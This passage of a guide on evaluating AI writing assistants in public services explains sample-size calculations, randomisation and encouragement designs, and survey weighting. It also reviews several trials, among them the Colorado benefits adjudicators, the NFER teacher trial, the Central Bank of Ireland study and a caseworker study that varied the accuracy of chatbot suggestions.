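Two groups of caseworkers will differ a little by luck. Call the spread of output between caseworkers $\sigma$ (its standard deviation) and the smallest effect worth detecting $\delta$. With $n$ people in each group, luck typically moves the difference between the averages by $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 times as large as that. Rearranging gives

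$$n = 2 \times 2.8^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

If the spread is 30% and the department wants to detect a 5% effect, it needs

$$16 \times \left(\frac{30}{5}\right)^2 = 576$$

people in each group. That is 1,152 in total, compared with the 20,000 licences in the UK's cross-government Copilot trial.

Halving the effect a trial must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. If licences pay for themselves at 16 minutes a day, or 3.6% of the working day, the department needs about 1,100 people in each group to detect that effect. Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, registered a trial with only 10 to 20 Australian public servants, each doing two tasks with AI and two without. Even with 20 people, which gives 40 tasks on each side, the rule suggests that they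 could reliably detect only effects of about 19% or more, if the spread was again 30%. Comparing each person's work with AI to their own work without it would let the trial detect somewhat smaller effects.

A baseline reduces the number needed. If caseworkers' output before and during the trial has a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the baseline cuts the number from 576 to about 294. A large comparison group also helps, and it requires no extra licences. With some 5,700 caseworkers on the waiting list, about 300 licences would be enough to detect a 5% effect even without a baseline.

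Detecting an effect takes fewer people than measuring it precisely enough for a budget, though. With 576 people in each group and no baseline, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so if a pilot finds a 5% gain, the true gain could be anywhere from 1.5% to 8.5%. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 6,900 people in each group.

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, tells evaluators to publish these calculations and to use larger samples when a policy is expensive, hard to reverse or risky. By that standard, a department needs a larger trial before cutting posts than before renewing licences.

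### People, teams or claims?

A lottery among individuals works badly if colleagues share what the assistant produces. Suppose the assistant raises licence holders' output by 6%, and their colleagues gain 2% by borrowing letters it drafted. The trial will show a gain of only 4%.

The department can avoid most of this by randomising whole teams, but it then needs more people, because members of a team tend to resemble each other. The number needed rises by a factor of

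$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the size of a team and $\rho$ is the correlation between teammates' output. With 12 people in a team and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.55, so each group needs about 893 people, or 75 teams.

A small office can randomise by day instead. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* gives the example of 12 grant officers who work for 20 days, with six chosen at random each day to use AI. That produces 120 officer-days with AI and 120 without (the guidance gives 60 of each, which seems to be a mistake).

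| What chance selects | Where it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff decide claims alone | Colleagues share AI outputs |
| Teams | Staff share letters and advice | One unusual team can sway the result |
| Days or weeks | Small offices | Staff reuse what they learned from the tool |
| Claims | Tools that check one file at a time | Staff may put off claims that they have to do without AI |
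| Each office's start date | Everyone will get the tool eventually | Other changes may happen during the roll-out |

Evaluators call the last design a *stepped-wedge* trial. At any point in the roll-out, they can compare offices that have the tool with those still waiting for it.

### When everyone already has AI

If all staff already have an assistant, the department can use an *encouragement design*, in which it randomly invites some of them to training. It then compares everyone it invited with everyone it didn't, whether or not they attended.

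Suppose 70% of the staff invited to training use the assistant regularly, compared with 30% of the others, and the invited group's output is 2% higher. Dividing the 2% by the 40-point difference in use gives a gain of 5% among people who became regular users because of the invitation. This assumes that the training raises output only by getting people to use AI. If it also teaches them to write clearer letters, the calculation will count that improvement as a gain from AI.

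Encouragement designs need large samples because most people don't change their behaviour when invited. To detect the 2% difference, the department needs 3,600 people in each group. If invitations raised regular use by only 10 points, the expected difference would shrink to 0.5%, and the department would need 57,600 people per group.

Large training programmes may be able to reach such numbers. According to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, the American programme InnovateUS has trained more than 250,000 public servants in AI and related skills, but still has to find out whether the training changes their everyday work. Where a course has more applicants than places, allocating the places by lottery would help to show whether it does.

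### Trials in the public sector

An unemployment benefits office in Colorado ran a trial much like the one described above. When it is unclear why someone left a job, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to the worker, the former employer or both. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested an AI tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. Eight adjudicators worked on past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, starting with one or the other at random. Software timed their work on 788 drafts. Reviewers then compared drafts in pairs without knowing how they had been produced.

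All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and half thought it saved time. The measured saving was four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance, and reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with the tool. With only eight people, the trial could have missed a saving of half a minute, though probably not one of several minutes.

A before-and-after comparison with the office's old files would also have been misleading, because the office could have credited the tool with an improvement that happened without it. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the office had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But the questions adjudicators wrote *without* the tool during the trial did even better against the originals, 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time, or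 taken more care because they were in a study.

The result is weak evidence about current AI. The tool used a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model, because claimants' data had to stay on the state's own systems. Some staff may also have benefited more than others. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it.

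*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in England that combined diaries with random assignment. It covered 68 schools and 259 science teachers over ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. Teachers in half the schools used ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, while the others used no generative AI.

*ChatGPT for lesson planning and preparation* reports a trial run by the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER). Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons in the trial, while the others spent 81.5. The saving was 25.3 minutes a week, or 31%, with no evidence of a difference in the quality of the materials.

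These teachers recorded their own time, but the comparison came from schools without ChatGPT. The diaries could still be biased, because teachers knew which group they were in and those who liked ChatGPT may have rounded their times down. If both groups understated their time by the same proportion, the 31% would still be right but the 25.3 minutes would be too low.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) tested tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. The tools' effect depended on the task.

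| Task | Quality with AI | Minutes with AI | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a long document | 17% higher | 33 | 50 |
| Analysing insurance data | 12% lower | 33.5 | 32.5 |

The graders didn't know who had used AI, but the marking scheme may have favoured those who had. Some staff without AI answered questions with little more than "yes" or "no", which earned at most one point out of four. As many as 35% of them did so on one question, compared with fewer than 5% of staff with AI. Part of the higher quality may therefore come from longer answers to badly worded questions. A rehearsal on a few old documents might have caught the bad wording. Staff also timed themselves, and about a quarter of participants dropped out. Fitzpatrick and colleagues described these problems to help other public bodies plan their own trials.

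Public records can also show what happens to the people a service is for. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) is a randomised evaluation of a computer-generated risk score for child-protection supervisors in Northampton County, in the US. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. A risk score is very different from a writing assistant, but a benefits office could track outcomes for its claimants in the same way.

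### If a department can afford only a survey

A survey is much more useful if staff with and without the tool report how long a recent task took than if users estimate how much time they saved. Researchers can check the reported times by watching someone work.

The case system should select the task each person reports on, such as the last claim they closed the previous morning. If people choose for themselves, they may describe their most memorable success. Each person should report whether a colleague had to correct the work. If the department also wants opinions about savings, the form should offer as many options for time lost as for time saved.

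Analysts can then use usage logs to correct for who answered the survey. In this invented example, heavy users were much more likely to answer than other licence holders.

| Use of the tool | Average saving (minutes a day) | Share of respondents | Share of licence holders in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 30 | 60% | 25% |
| Light | 10 | 35% | 45% |
| None | 0 | 5% | 30% |

The average saving among respondents is 21.5 minutes, but weighting each group by its share of licence holders lowers it to 12 minutes. This correction assumes that light users who answered save as much as those who didn't.

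Finally, researchers should time a random subsample in each group. Suppose staff with the tool report an average of 40 minutes per task but actually take 48, while staff without it correctly report 55. The estimated saving falls from 15 minutes to 7. The department can apply each group's correction to the rest of that group's answers. But accurate timing doesn't remove selection bias, so a lottery is worth holding even when a survey is the only way to measure the result.

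In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR used inconsistent answers to similar questions to identify careless responses, and removed 10 of 359 respondents. It would also shorten the survey next time because many people complained of fatigue.

### What official guidance recommends

The UK government already recommends much of this. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* advises departments to plan an evaluation while they are still designing a policy, and to find out how staff carried out the policy, what it changed and whether it was worth the money. It says evaluators should base estimates of value for money on observed data as far as possible and compare them with the forecasts in the original business case. For an AI assistant, that would mean checking whether staff saved as much time as the business case forecast.

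The 2026 edition also recommends publishing evaluation plans in advance and sharing the computer code, according to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). A new annex covers "test and learn", in which teams try out a policy and adjust it before a full evaluation. The book's section on AI covers using AI to *carry out* evaluations. Advice on evaluating AI tools is in the separate guidance on AI interventions, which tells officials to record which model they tested, check whether effects differ between groups, and evaluate again as the tool changes.

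That guidance also shows how hard it can be to choose an outcome to measure. In one of its invented examples, officials with an AI fraud checker reject 10% of grant applications, compared with 5% for officials without it. To find out whether the extra rejections are correct, the evaluators compare successful appeals between the two groups and find no difference. Appeals are easy to count, but people who are wrongly refused a grant don't always appeal. Reassessing a random sample of applications would be a safer test.

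Departments don't have to follow most of this advice. The Magenta Book lists evaluation as mandatory only in certain cases involving regulations and overseas aid, not for buying office software.

### Cost, delay and fairness

A trial like this costs much less than the licences. If reviewers check 2,400 claims at 30 minutes each and two analysts spend six months on the trial, it would cost about £86,000, using the earlier staff cost of £50,000 a year. Licences for all 6,000 caseworkers would cost about £1.6 million a year at £270 each.

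The trial needn't delay anything either. The department can afford only 600 licences this year, so a lottery would change who gets them but not when. The baseline already exists, and the English teachers' trial took only ten weeks.

Some staff will think it unfair that colleagues get the assistant first, but someone has to wait when licences are scarce. A lottery gives a busy caseworker the same chance as an enthusiast who applies within the hour. In 2024 and 2025, a large technology company randomly chose which sales and support staff got a set of AI tools first, then gave them to everyone, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*.

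Fairness to claimants matters more, since a mistake could leave someone without money for rent. Reviewers should check some claims every week, and the department should decide beforehand on the error rate at which it will stop the trial.

### Staff who won't go without AI, and tools that keep changing

Some staff may refuse to give up AI, as programmers did in METR's second trial. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also randomise people instead of tasks. Participants would then have less reason to hold back the tasks they most want to use AI for, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

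A department has an advantage over METR because its records cover all its caseworkers, not just those who agree to join a study. If staff already depend on an assistant, the department can also leave it in place and randomly give some of them a newer version or a more expensive licence. This will show whether the upgrade is worth buying, but not the total benefit of AI.

New versions of the tool will also arrive during a trial. To account for this, the department can give out licences in stages, say to 600 people in January and another 600 in July, with a new lottery each time. It can then compare each group's first three months with the same months for staff still waiting. If the July group gains more than the January group did, the newer version may be better, though colleagues may also have taught the later group how to use it. Once everyone has a licence, the department can test each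 major update by giving it to a random half of staff a few weeks early.

Researchers can also design a trial whose results will stay useful after the model is replaced. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities and other nonprofits on the rules for food benefits. Some caseworkers saw no suggestions, while the others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set at levels from 53% to 100%.

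| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

An office could test a new model on the same kind of questions, then use these results to estimate how much the model would help staff. The estimate would be rough, because caseworkers took the test without the manuals and search engines they normally use. But the table suggests that replacing a fairly accurate assistant with a nearly perfect one wouldn't bring a large improvement, because caseworkers often ignored correct suggestions.
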